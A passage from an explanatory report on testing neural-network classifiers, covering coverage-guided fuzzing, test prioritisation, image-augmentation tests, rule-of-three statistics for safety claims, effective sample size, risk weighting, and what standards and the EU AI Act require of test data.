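| Test input $(x_1,x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Coverage so far |
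|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| (0.1, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 75% |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 100% |

The second test doesn't increase coverage because it resembles the first. The calculation uses no labels, so coverage reaches 100% whether the network's answers are right or wrong. Coverage also depends on the threshold, and at 0.35 the same tests would reach only 75%.

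Testers often use coverage to guide fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly alters images the network classifies correctly and looks for versions it gets wrong. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage measures on MNIST, SVHN, German traffic signs and CIFAR-100. A run took about two hours on average with the fastest measure and more than two days with the slowest. Retraining on the failures raised accuracy on other fuzzed images by an average of 77.5 percentage points, and the choice of measure made little difference. Networks usually improve on the kind of fault they were trained on, as MNIST-C showed, so the gain may not extend to other faults.

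### Does coverage find faults?

Advocates of coverage assume that tests which exercise more of a network will reveal more errors. Guo and colleagues list this link as an open problem. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, object that coverage does not correspond to changes that are meaningful to people, such as blur or zoom, and ignores how these changes combine. A lane detector may handle fog and motion blur separately but fail when they occur together.

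Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by using 15 methods to pick between 50 and 200 inputs from a large unlabelled collection, then counting how many of them the network got wrong. The table below averages their results by type of data. The "Surprise" method picks inputs for which the network's internal activity is far from its activity on training examples with the same predicted label, relative to the distance to other classes.

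| Data | Settings | Random choice | Neuron coverage | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 7 | 14.1 | 6.0 | 85.5 |
| Android apps (harmful or not) | 7 | 5.4 | 19.4 | 112.8 |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 7 | 26.4 | 1.6 | 120.3 |
| Steering angles from driving images | 8 | 38.3 | 66.1 | Not applicable |

On the driving data, neuron coverage found 73% more mistakes than random selection and was in the best group of methods in six of the eight settings. On MNIST, it found fewer than half as many mistakes as random selection. One setting with adversarial images accounts for most of that shortfall, and the two methods performed about equally in the other six MNIST settings. A team that tested neuron coverage only on MNIST would have had good reason to drop a method that is useful for driving.

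The type of task can't fully explain why results varied across datasets. The driving networks predict an angle and the others choose a class, but even among the classification tasks, coverage was much better than random choice on apps and much worse on film reviews. The surprise method worked well on digits, apps and film reviews, so its success on MNIST carried over to the other two classification tasks. It can't be used on the steering networks because it needs a predicted class.

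### From digits to a taxiing aircraft

Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison with TaxiNet, an aviation system that an industrial partner designed as a research prototype. TaxiNet uses images of the runway from a taxiing aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The researchers wanted to rank unlabelled test images so that people could label the most likely failures first.

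Each ranking of the tests was scored by counting the failures found so far after every test, adding up the counts, and dividing by the total for a perfect ranking. If 5 of 20 tests fail, a perfect ranking puts those five first and its counts add up to 90. A ranking whose counts add up to 83 scores $83/90=92\%$. A random order scores 58% on average in this example, and closer to 50% when failures are rare. The table gives the results of one method, which runs a network 100 times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The last column is calculated from the share of failures.

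| Network | Accuracy on test images | Score of the ranking | Expected score of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 95.7% | 93.6% | 51% |
| MNIST, network B | 89.7% | 91.2% | 53% |
| MNIST, network C | 86.1% | 89.4% | 54% |
| MNIST, network D | 72.9% | 88.0% | 58% |
| TaxiNet, MobileNet | 97.7% | 86.2% | 51% |
| TaxiNet, SimpleNet | 90.5% | 77.6% | 52% |

The main conclusion carried over, because the ranking was far better than a random order on both tasks, but the size of the benefit did not. Byun and colleagues also concluded that ranking works better for more accurate networks. That is true within each task but not across tasks, since the better TaxiNet network is right far more often than MNIST network D, yet its ranking scores lower.

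On MNIST, ranking by softmax confidence and ranking by surprise both did about as well as the repeated runs, with less computation. Byun and colleagues report no results for either method on the aviation task, where TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes. TaxiNet's images came from a flight simulator, with one runway and one type of aircraft, so the comparison does not cover images from real cameras.

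### Altered images at a surveillance company

In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied image retrieval, in which a system receives one picture and searches a collection for others of the same category. They tested Amazon's Titan and the open-source OpenCLIP on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and about 20,000 real images from March Networks, a video-surveillance company that funded the work. They altered the images in about 50 ways and counted how often the systems returned a picture from the wrong category.

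The numbers below are odds ratios for Titan, meaning the odds of a failure with the alteration divided by the odds without it. A higher number means more failures. De Silva and colleagues advise using only the order within each column, because the altered and unaltered tests retrieved different numbers of pictures.

| Alteration | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | March Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated weather | 0.947 | 0.212 | 1.216 |
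| Rotation | 0.729 | 0.171 | 0.885 |
| Shuffled pieces | 0.618 | 0.469 | 1.277 |
| Mirror image | 0.530 | 0.188 | 0.970 |
| Black and white specks | 0.432 | 0.179 | 1.176 |
| Shift | 0.255 | 0.166 | 1.136 |

Simulated weather was among the most damaging changes on all three datasets, so a tester could have learned that from CIFAR-10. Rotation was the second most damaging of these six changes on CIFAR-10 and shifting the least, but shifting did more damage than rotation on the company's images. OpenCLIP showed the same reversal. A tester who followed the CIFAR-10 order would have spent time on rotation and neglected shifting, which mattered more.

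CIFAR-10 also failed to separate seven alterations, including shifting, brightness changes and elastic stretching. All seven have an odds ratio of 0.255 for Titan, while on the company's images their ratios range from 1.000 to 1.136. Such different alterations would not normally have exactly the same effect, so the result may partly be a quirk of the experiment. De Silva and colleagues also tested each alteration at only one strength, and a milder or stronger version could change the order.

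### Are the generated tests valid?

A generated test is valid only if the altered image is recognisable and its original label is still correct. If a program turns a handwritten 6 upside down, a classifier that answers 9 has made no mistake. Counting that answer as a failure would overstate both the number of faults the test generator finds and the classifier's error rate.

In De Silva and colleagues' comparison of methods, shuffling pieces of the image and repainting it in another artistic style caused some of the most failures, but also produced some of the least realistic images. Simulated weather offered a better balance between finding failures and keeping images realistic, though it changed the CIFAR-10 images so much that some apparent failures may be reasonable responses to a different picture. The researchers therefore treat the failure counts for such strong alterations as upper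 limits.

Checking realism automatically is difficult on images this small. Two vision-language models and human raters scored 300 images from each dataset, on a scale that De Silva and colleagues converted to a maximum of 18:

| Judge | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | March Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.7 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA | 12.4 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.5 | 15.6 | 13.5 |

Qwen2.5-VL's scores were closer to the human average than LLaVA's on the company's images but far too harsh on CIFAR-10. A team that chose its automated judge on CIFAR-10 would have picked LLaVA, which was further from the human average on the company's images. LLaVA's scores also moved by almost three points when the instructions were reworded. For a safety evaluation, people should check at least a sample of the generated images that count as failures.

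### Finding failures is different from measuring their rate

Even valid tests give a misleading error rate if a program chose them because the network was likely to get them wrong. Zhang and colleagues used each set of chosen inputs to estimate the network's accuracy on the whole collection. Across the classification tasks, estimates from randomly chosen inputs were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, the smallest error of any method. Estimates from the surprise method, which was the best at finding mistakes, were off by 73.1 points.

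One of their MNIST networks classifies 98.7% of the test digits correctly, but its accuracy would appear to be about 48% if measured on the inputs that the surprise method picked. Those inputs can help a developer repair the network, but a buyer who wants to know how often it fails needs a random sample of the inputs it will receive in use.

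## How much test data does a safety claim need, and of what kind?

A buyer needs a larger random sample to demonstrate a lower failure rate. A perfect score on 10,000 independent test images shows only that the error rate is probably below 0.03%, and many safety functions must fail far less often than that. Images that share a writer, a camera or a street provide less evidence than the same number of independent images. The mix of inputs and the harm that each kind of mistake causes also matter. European law and engineering guidance therefore call for test data that suit the system's purpose, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 suit the purpose of almost no real system.

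### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a classifier labels all of $n$ independent test images correctly. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a perfect score is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

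The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 10,000 images it gives 0.03%, so a classifier with a perfect score on MNIST could still make up to three mistakes in every 10,000 new digits from the same source. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Mistakes on the test set raise the upper limit on the true error rate. With one mistake the limit is about $4.7/n$, with four it is $9.2/n$, and with nine it is $15.7/n$. The MNIST record of nine errors on 10,000 test digits would therefore support, at best, a claim that the error rate is no more than 0.16%, even if nobody had used those digits to select the networks.

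A test that allows no mistakes also rejects many good systems. Suppose a buyer accepts an error rate of at most 0.1% and tests with 3,000 images, allowing no mistakes. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. With 10,000 images the buyer can allow four mistakes, and the same classifier passes 44% of the time. With 30,000 images the buyer can allow 20, and it passes 92% of the time. A test of 3,000 images can support the claim if the classifier makes no mistakes, but a developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs about ten times as many images or a much better classifier.

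### The failure rates that safety functions must meet

Many industries sort safety functions into levels, each with a rough limit on how often the function may fail. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) collects these limits and compares them with the error rates of image classifiers. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets limits per use for functions that act only occasionally and per hour for those that run all the time. The last column applies the rule of three to each limit.

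| Safety level | Highest failure rate | Testing without a failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 (lowest) | 1 in 10 uses | 29 uses |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | 1 in 100 uses | 299 uses |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | 1 in 1,000 uses | 2,995 uses |
| IEC 61508, level 4 (highest) | 1 in 10,000 uses | 29,956 uses |
| Aviation, lowest level with a limit | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours (four months) |
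| Cars, lowest level (such as rear lights) | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million hours (342 years) |
| Cars, highest level (such as unwanted airbag release) | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |
| Aviation, highest level | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |

A perfect score on an ordinary test set of 10,000 images would comfortably meet the per-use limit for level 3 but not level 4. The hourly limits require far more data. A camera system that classifies ten images per second handles 36,000 an hour, so Lohn calculates that it would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail less than once in 1,000 hours. To demonstrate that accuracy, the system would have to classify about 108 million independent images without a mistake.

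In 2020 the best ImageNet classifiers still misclassified more than one picture in ten. Lohn concluded that the main problem was reliability rather than testing, because no test could certify systems that failed so often. The CIFAR-10 record of about 39 errors in 10,000 would now meet the per-use limit for level 2, but it is still more than 100,000 times too high for the camera.

This comparison is too harsh in counting every misread image as a failure of the whole system. A vehicle that misreads one frame and corrects itself a tenth of a second later usually does no harm. Lohn points out that the levels apply to whole functions, and that engineers can build a reliable function from less reliable parts. The car standard, for example, lets them replace one component at the highest level with two independent ones at a lower level.

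A safety argument that combines separate tests of two sensors depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000. If the radar instead misses 10% of the obstacles that the camera misses, perhaps because both work poorly in heavy rain, the joint rate is one in 1,000. A tester can check each sensor alone with about 300 obstacles, but checking the joint rate directly takes about 30,000. Testers can rely on the smaller tests only if they have other good evidence that the sensors fail independently.

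Lohn also warns against treating the levels as only tolerable failure rates. Some standards, including DO-178C for aircraft and the US military's MIL-STD-882E, don't assign numerical rates to software failures. For conventional software, they rely largely on how engineers specified, wrote and reviewed the program. A neural network's weights come from training, and engineers can't review them line by line in the same way, so a safety claim depends more on the test data.

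### Counting miles instead of images

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In the United States, human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A fleet of 10,000 could do it in six weeks (Kalra, 2016, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*), but all of those cars would be on the road before anyone had shown that they were safe.

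Measuring a failure rate takes much more driving than showing that it lies below a limit. If testers observe $x$ failures, the margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{x}$ failures, or a share $\delta=1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the total. Hence

$$x=\left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2 .$$

Estimating a failure rate to within 20% requires observing 96 failures, however common or rare failures are. At the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the fleet of 100 cars. The same formula applies to digits. If a classifier gets 0.2% of digits wrong, measuring its error rate to within 20% takes 48,000 test digits, almost five times as many as the MNIST test set contains.

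Kalra and Paddock thought that test-driving alone could never show that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale. Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached their first figure with driverless taxis already in service in US cities. The taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 rate. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of showing that the taxis have a lower death rate than human drivers.

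The same miles are far more informative about injuries, which are more common. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies that its taxis had about 185. By the formula above, that is enough to estimate the taxis' injury crash rate to within about 14%. The comparison with human drivers is less certain because it also depends on how well Waymo estimated the number of crashes they would have had on the same streets.

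### Why 4,999 digits may count as 810

All of these calculations assume independent trials, which digits by the same person are not. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between mistakes on two digits by the same writer. It is 0 if knowing about one mistake tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if a classifier gets either all of a writer's digits right or all of them wrong. For $m$ digits by one writer, the variance of the number of mistakes is

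$$m\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr],$$

where the bracket would be 1 for independent digits. A test set of $n$ digits, with $m$ from each writer, is therefore only as informative as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Statisticians call this the effective sample size. For the 4,999 test digits that Yadav and Bottou traced to 48 census workers, $m$ is about 104. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the denominator is $1+103\times0.05=6.15$ and the 4,999 digits count as about 810. The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation:

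| Correlation between a writer's mistakes | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,999 | 0.06% |
| 0.005 | about 3,300 | 0.09% |
| 0.02 | about 1,630 | 0.18% |
| 0.05 | about 810 | 0.37% |
| 0.2 | about 230 | 1.3% |

In NIST's 1992 experiment, error rates varied between blocks of 50 writers somewhat more than they would by chance if all the digits were independent. The excess suggests a correlation between about 0.004 and 0.03, so 0.05 is probably pessimistic for the classifier in that experiment. The estimate is rough because each comparison used only ten blocks. A newer network could have a higher correlation, since its few remaining mistakes may come from a handful of unusual writers.

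More digits from the same people help less and less. At a correlation of 0.05, the effective size for 48 writers cannot exceed $48/0.05=960$, however many digits each of them writes. The students' half of the test set has about 20 digits from each of 250 people, so its 5,001 digits have an effective size of about 2,560 at the same correlation, three times that of the census workers' half.

Yadav and Bottou treated the digits as independent when they gave LeNet's error rate as 0.82%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. If nearly all the mistakes are on the students' digits, as they probably are, and errors on the same person's digits have a correlation of 0.05, the margin grows from 0.18 to about 0.25 points. The increase is modest, but it would be much larger for a test set with hundreds of images per person.

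Video is a more extreme case. A car that approaches a stop sign for three seconds at 30 frames per second records 90 pictures of the same sign in the same light. If the correlation between mistakes on those frames is 0.5, the 90 pictures give about as much information about the error rate as two independent pictures. A developer who reports results on a million frames should therefore report how many different signs, streets and days they came from.

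### From digits to postal codes

A postal machine has to read all five digits of a code correctly. If mistakes are independent and each digit has an error rate of $p$, the share of codes with at least one mistake is

$$1-(1-p)^5 .$$

The table applies this to three measured error rates. One person usually writes the whole code, so errors in the last column are not treated as independent. The assumption there is that the error rate varies enough between writers to give errors in the same code a correlation of 0.05.

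| Measured on | Digit error rate | Misread codes, independent mistakes | Misread codes, correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet variant, usual MNIST test digits | 0.82% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| LeNet variant, recovered MNIST digits | 1.08% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| NIST's 1992 classifier, trained on census workers and tested on students | 6.8% | 29.7% | 27.3% |

At these rates, an office that handles 100,000 letters a day would misread about 4,000, 5,300 and 29,700 codes a day if the mistakes are independent. Correlation would lower these counts only slightly, by putting several mistakes into the same code.

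With a margin of 0.2 points on its error rate, LeNet would misread between 3.1% and 5.0% of codes, a small range compared with the jump to 29.7%. The last row comes from an older and weaker classifier, which misread 1.7% of digits, or 8.2% of codes, from the kind of writer it was trained on. Testing it on new writers still raised the share of misread codes by more than 20 percentage points.

Now suppose that the postal service tolerates one misread code in 1,000. The error rate per digit can then be at most 0.02%. By the rule of three, showing this requires a system to read 15,000 independent digits without a mistake. The MNIST test set is too small because it has only 10,000 digits. Even a perfect score on it would be consistent with an error rate of 0.03%, which could mean 150 misread codes a day.

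### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

The postal example counts every misread code alike. To take account of how common each kind of input is and how much harm its mistakes do, let $q_k$ be the share of kind $k$ among the inputs in use, $e_k$ the error rate on that kind and $c_k$ the average harm of such a mistake. The expected harm per input is

$$\text{risk}=\sum_k q_k\,e_k\,c_k .$$

A hypothetical driverless warehouse truck uses camera images to classify the aisle ahead as empty, containing a box or containing a person. A developer tests two classifiers on equal numbers of each kind of picture. The figures below are invented, and the harm of stopping needlessly in an empty aisle is set at 1.

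| | Share in use | Harm of a mistake | Error rate, classifier A | Error rate, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | 90% | 1 | 1% | 4% |
| Box | 9% | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Person | 1% | 10,000 | 4% | 1% |
| **Error on the test set** | | | **2.0%** | **2.0%** |
| **Error in use** | | | **1.0%** | **3.7%** |
| **Harm per 1,000 pictures** | | | **4,018** | **1,045** |

Both classifiers score 98% on the test set. In the warehouse, A makes far fewer mistakes than B but does almost four times as much harm, because it misses more people. A manager who compared only their accuracy in the warehouse would choose A, the more harmful classifier.

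Nobody can say exactly how many needless stops are as bad as missing a person, but the manager only needs to decide whether the number is above or below 90. If it is above 90, B is the better choice.

The car industry uses grades instead of precise harm figures. In the scheme that Lohn describes, engineers grade each possible failure for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means a driver can hardly control the situation). The sum of the three grades determines the safety level. A sum of 10 gives the highest level, D, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and anything lower gets no level. The exposure grade is a coarse operational profile, and the severity grade is a coarse harm weight.

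Rare inputs also change how a tester should collect data. In a random sample of 10,000 pictures from the warehouse, only about 100 would show a person. Even if the classifier recognised them all, the upper limit on its miss rate for people would still be 3% by the rule of three. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000 pictures of people, which means 300,000 random pictures. Collecting the 3,000 on purpose takes much less work. The tester can then measure the error rate for each kind of picture separately and weight the results by how often each kind occurs in use.

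The same reasoning applies to unusual conditions. Lohn suggests that certifiers might group inputs by how far they are from the training data, estimate how often each group occurs, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. Suppose 95% of a system's inputs are ordinary and have an error rate of 0.1%, 4% are foggy and have an error rate of 5%, and 1% are very unusual and have an error rate of 40%. The overall error rate is then about 0.7%, and more than half of the errors come from the rarest 1% of inputs. More testing on ordinary inputs would hardly improve the estimate of the overall rate.

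Differences this large occur in practice. Lohn cites results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the mid-2010s, which got 3.1% of words wrong when people read newspaper text aloud, 22.9% with Indian accents and 42.6% with simulated background noise. Human transcribers got 5.0%, 22.2% and 31.3% wrong on the same recordings. An error rate for such a system means little unless we know who will be speaking and where.

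### Estimating accuracy from a few hundred labels

A system in use often records plenty of inputs, but somebody has to label them before they can be used for testing. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared eight ways to choose which inputs to label. They wanted to estimate the error rate accurately while finding as many mistakes as possible for the developers to fix.

Several of the methods favour inputs that the network is likely to get wrong, then correct the estimate by giving each mistake a smaller weight if its input was more likely to be chosen. If there are $N$ recorded inputs, the tester labels $n$ of them, $\pi_i$ is the chance of picking input $i$ on each draw, and $z_i$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

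$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}.$$

For example, a network might classify 1,000 recorded images and get 30 wrong out of the 100 on which its confidence is low and 9 wrong out of the 900 on which it is high. Its true error rate is then 3.9%, and a random sample of 200 would contain about eight mistakes. If the tester instead draws 100 images from each group, they can expect 30 mistakes from the low-confidence group and one from the high-confidence group. The raw error rate is 15.5%, which is far too high. The formula corrects this by counting each low-confidence mistake as 0.1 percentage points and each high-confidence mistake as 0.9, which gives $30\times0.1+0.9=3.9\%$.

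This tester finds almost four times as many mistakes as a random sample would, and the standard error falls from about 1.4 to 1.0 percentage points. But the estimate depends heavily on a few confident mistakes. If the sample happens to contain two of them instead of one, the estimate jumps to 4.8%.

Guerriero and colleagues tested the methods on nine classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles, using 200 labels per run and 30 runs. The table gives the average number of mistakes found when the network's confidence guided which inputs to label. "Weighted sampling" is the simplest form of the method in the example.

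| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Weighted sampling | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST (searches near mistakes it has already found) | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

Most methods estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling. DeepEST and a two-stage method were clearly worse, and the two-stage method sometimes produced wild estimates because of confident mistakes. Weighted sampling was a good compromise, though random sampling gave better estimates on CIFAR-100 when confidence guided the choice. Random sampling was the most stable method as the number of labels grew from 50 to 800. Some other methods had their smallest error with fewer than 800 labels, so extra labels did not reliably improve their estimates.

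For the steering networks, the benefit of weighted sampling depended on the measure used to set the weights. Weighting by one measure of how unusual the network's internal activity was revealed 32.7 large steering errors per 200 labels in one network, compared with 17.7 for random sampling. Two other measures, based on how well a second network could reconstruct the image, brought almost no gain.

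For the image classifiers, the "operational" data were MNIST and CIFAR images the team had kept out of training, so the experiment did not include a change of conditions. The correction would still work after such a change, because it uses labels from the new inputs and needs only the known probability of selecting each one. But the sampling might become less efficient, since a network can give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

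A few hundred labels are too few for a strict safety claim. If a random sample of 200 contains no mistakes, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1.5% on the error rate. These methods suit monitoring a system that makes mistakes fairly often, such as the nine classifiers in the study, whose accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%.

### Reshaping an old test set

Sometimes a developer can't label new data at all, or may not even store it for reasons of privacy. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, proposed a way to adapt the original test set instead:

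1. While the system is in use, it records how often the outputs of selected neurons fall into each of several ranges. It keeps these counts and discards the images.
2. The developer runs the old test images through the network and makes the same counts.
3. An optimisation program finds the smallest number of test images to remove so that, for every neuron and every range, the two shares differ by no more than a limit $\varepsilon$.
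4. The developer measures the error rate again on the images that remain.

For a single neuron, the third step is easy. If 50 of 100 test images fall into some range but only 30% of the inputs in use do, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the program has to remove 28 images from that range, which leaves 22 of 72, or 30.6%. With many neurons, removing an image to correct one count can make another wrong, so the program has to choose the removals for all of them together.

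Cheng and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 20 neurons near the network's output. They made a test set with too many sevens, eights and nines, and a set of 5,300 "operational" images with far fewer. The program used no labels from the operational images, but reshaping the test set usually brought its mix of digits closer to theirs. The calculation typically took less than 15 minutes on a laptop.

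A closer mix of digits suggests a better estimate of the error rate, but the experiment did not measure whether the estimate improved. It also tested only the easiest kind of shift, in which familiar digits appear in new proportions. Removing images can't add kinds of input the test set never contained, such as crossed sevens. It also shrinks the test set, which makes the estimate less precise.

### What standards and laws ask of test data

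Official guidance seldom gives a number of test images. Most of it recommends that developers describe where their system will operate and justify their data against that description.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian in unusual clothing. It calls for developers to test known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI in vehicles and treats datasets as safety-related parts that engineers must specify, check and maintain. UL 4600, a 2020 US standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use, but does not set a pass mark on any dataset.

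The University of York's AMLAS method (2021) sets out how to build such a safety case for a machine learning component. Its criteria for data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and it requires a separate verification set that the development team can't see. In the 2024 edition of its machine learning guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency likewise asks applicants to define the operational design domain and show that their data are complete and representative of it.

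The EU's AI Act makes similar demands legally binding for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include safety components in transport and other critical infrastructure, AI in robot-assisted surgery, and software that sorts job applications. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Cars and aircraft mostly come under separate sectoral laws.

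These two articles do not yet bind anyone. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Rules for | Apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
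| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

A company that follows a harmonised standard, one officially recognised by the EU, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. Companies therefore have no harmonised standard for how large or varied a "sufficiently representative" test set must be.

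### Could a public benchmark qualify?

A dataset can be representative only of a particular use. MNIST might be fairly representative for a machine that reads neatly boxed digits from American forms from around 1990, if the machine prepared its images the way MNIST does. CIFAR-10 is harder to match to a use, because no real camera receives equal numbers of frogs, ships and trucks at 32 by 32 pixels. A developer who submitted a score on either dataset as the main evidence for a high-risk system would have little to say about the system's geographical or functional setting.

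A benchmark of tissue images might represent a hospital's work quite well if it were large, carefully labelled and drawn from several hospitals with similar patients and microscopes. The buyer would still have to check that its own patients and equipment were similar to theirs, and weight the results by how often it sees each disease.

Even such a dataset would not meet AMLAS's requirement for data that the developers can't see, unless the organisers kept part of it secret and ran the tests themselves. Keeping the test images secret would not make them resemble any particular buyer's inputs.

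A public test set can still help a buyer compare training methods or reject a system that fails on easy images. To measure the error rate in use, the postal service in the example would need at least 15,000 digits from envelopes it receives, preferably with no more than one envelope from each writer.

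## What does realistic test data look like, and where does it fall short?

A postal service testing a digit reader on its own envelopes has to decide which ones to collect. If it takes them all from one sorting office in one week, it may get thousands of digits and still miss faded ink or foreign handwriting. Engineers therefore start from a written list of the conditions the system has to work in, and collect test data to match. Such test sets reveal failures that MNIST and CIFAR-10 can't, but they easily miss conditions that nobody put on the list. Simulators can supply some of the missing cases, though their results don't always agree with real-world tests.

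### From a list of conditions to a test set

Engineers at Bosch compiled nine safety concerns about neural networks that interpret camera images in vehicles, and ten ways to reduce them (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*). Five of the concerns are about data. The data may represent the real world badly, the world may change later, rare dangerous situations may be missing, the test data may be too similar to the training data, and the labels may be wrong. The advice in the paper leads to roughly this procedure:

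1. List the conditions that matter, such as weather, road types and the objects that can appear. Include variation in the equipment, such as ageing sensors and small differences in where the factory mounts the camera.
2. Decide how many examples each condition needs. By the rule of three, 300 examples without a mistake support a claim of at most 1% error.
3. Collect a random sample from real use, and a separate set of cases that are known to be difficult.
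4. Label the examples by written rules, and record the conditions for each one as well as the correct answer.
5. Check which conditions, and which combinations of them, the collected data cover.
6. Keep the test data apart from the training data. Neighbouring frames of a video belong in the same set, and test data should come from other days and places.
7. Keep collecting data after release, then retrain and retest the system when its inputs change.

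Labelling test data usually costs more than collecting it. Byun and colleagues point out that inputs are often plentiful, but labelling them can't simply be automated, because a program that could label them reliably would make the network unnecessary.

People describe conditions in words such as "rain" or "dusk", but a network responds to patterns of pixels, so a sensible list of conditions can still omit something that affects the network's output. Willers and colleagues suggest also checking the raw images. A program compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the developers look for regions of this compressed space with little data. They acknowledge that nobody knows when a developer has done enough about any of the nine concerns.

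### A postal-code reader trained on MNIST

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) worked through such a procedure for an imaginary postal machine. The trial, in AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision, Annex 2* (2021), used a network trained on MNIST and began with five conditions that apply to every digit:

| Condition | Values |
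|---|---|
| Position in the frame | Top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right |
| Size | Small, medium, large |
| Contrast | High, low |
| Tilt | Straight, left, right |
| Thickness of the stroke | Narrow, medium, wide |

These give $4\times3\times2\times3\times3=216$ combinations, so a test set with 300 images of each would need 64,800 images. The shape of the digit adds more combinations. AIST describes a 9 by the size of its loop, whether the loop is closed, and the length and curve of its tail. That gives 16 shapes, and so $16\times216=3{,}456$ combinations for nines alone.

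A common way to reduce the work is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination:

$$\text{pair coverage}=\frac{\text{pairs of values that occur together in the test set}}{\text{all possible pairs of values}}$$

The five conditions have 89 pairs of settings, and each image covers ten of them, so a small test set can cover every pair. This is enough only if most failures come from one or two conditions at a time. A digit reader that fails only when digits are small, tilted and faint could pass, because the test set may not include an image with all three conditions.

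AIST removed one condition by writing a program that centres each digit. This makes the test set smaller, but the developers then have to check the program, and even the half-pixel centring error in MNIST affects accuracy.

In the coverage check, the MNIST test set had digits of every size, but in unequal numbers: 3,954 small, 4,447 medium and 1,598 large. When AIST combined size with the length of the pen stroke, all nine groups contained images. The smallest group had about 113 images, and the network misclassified one. That result is consistent with an error rate of up to 4%, so the group counts as covered but provides little information about how often the network fails there.

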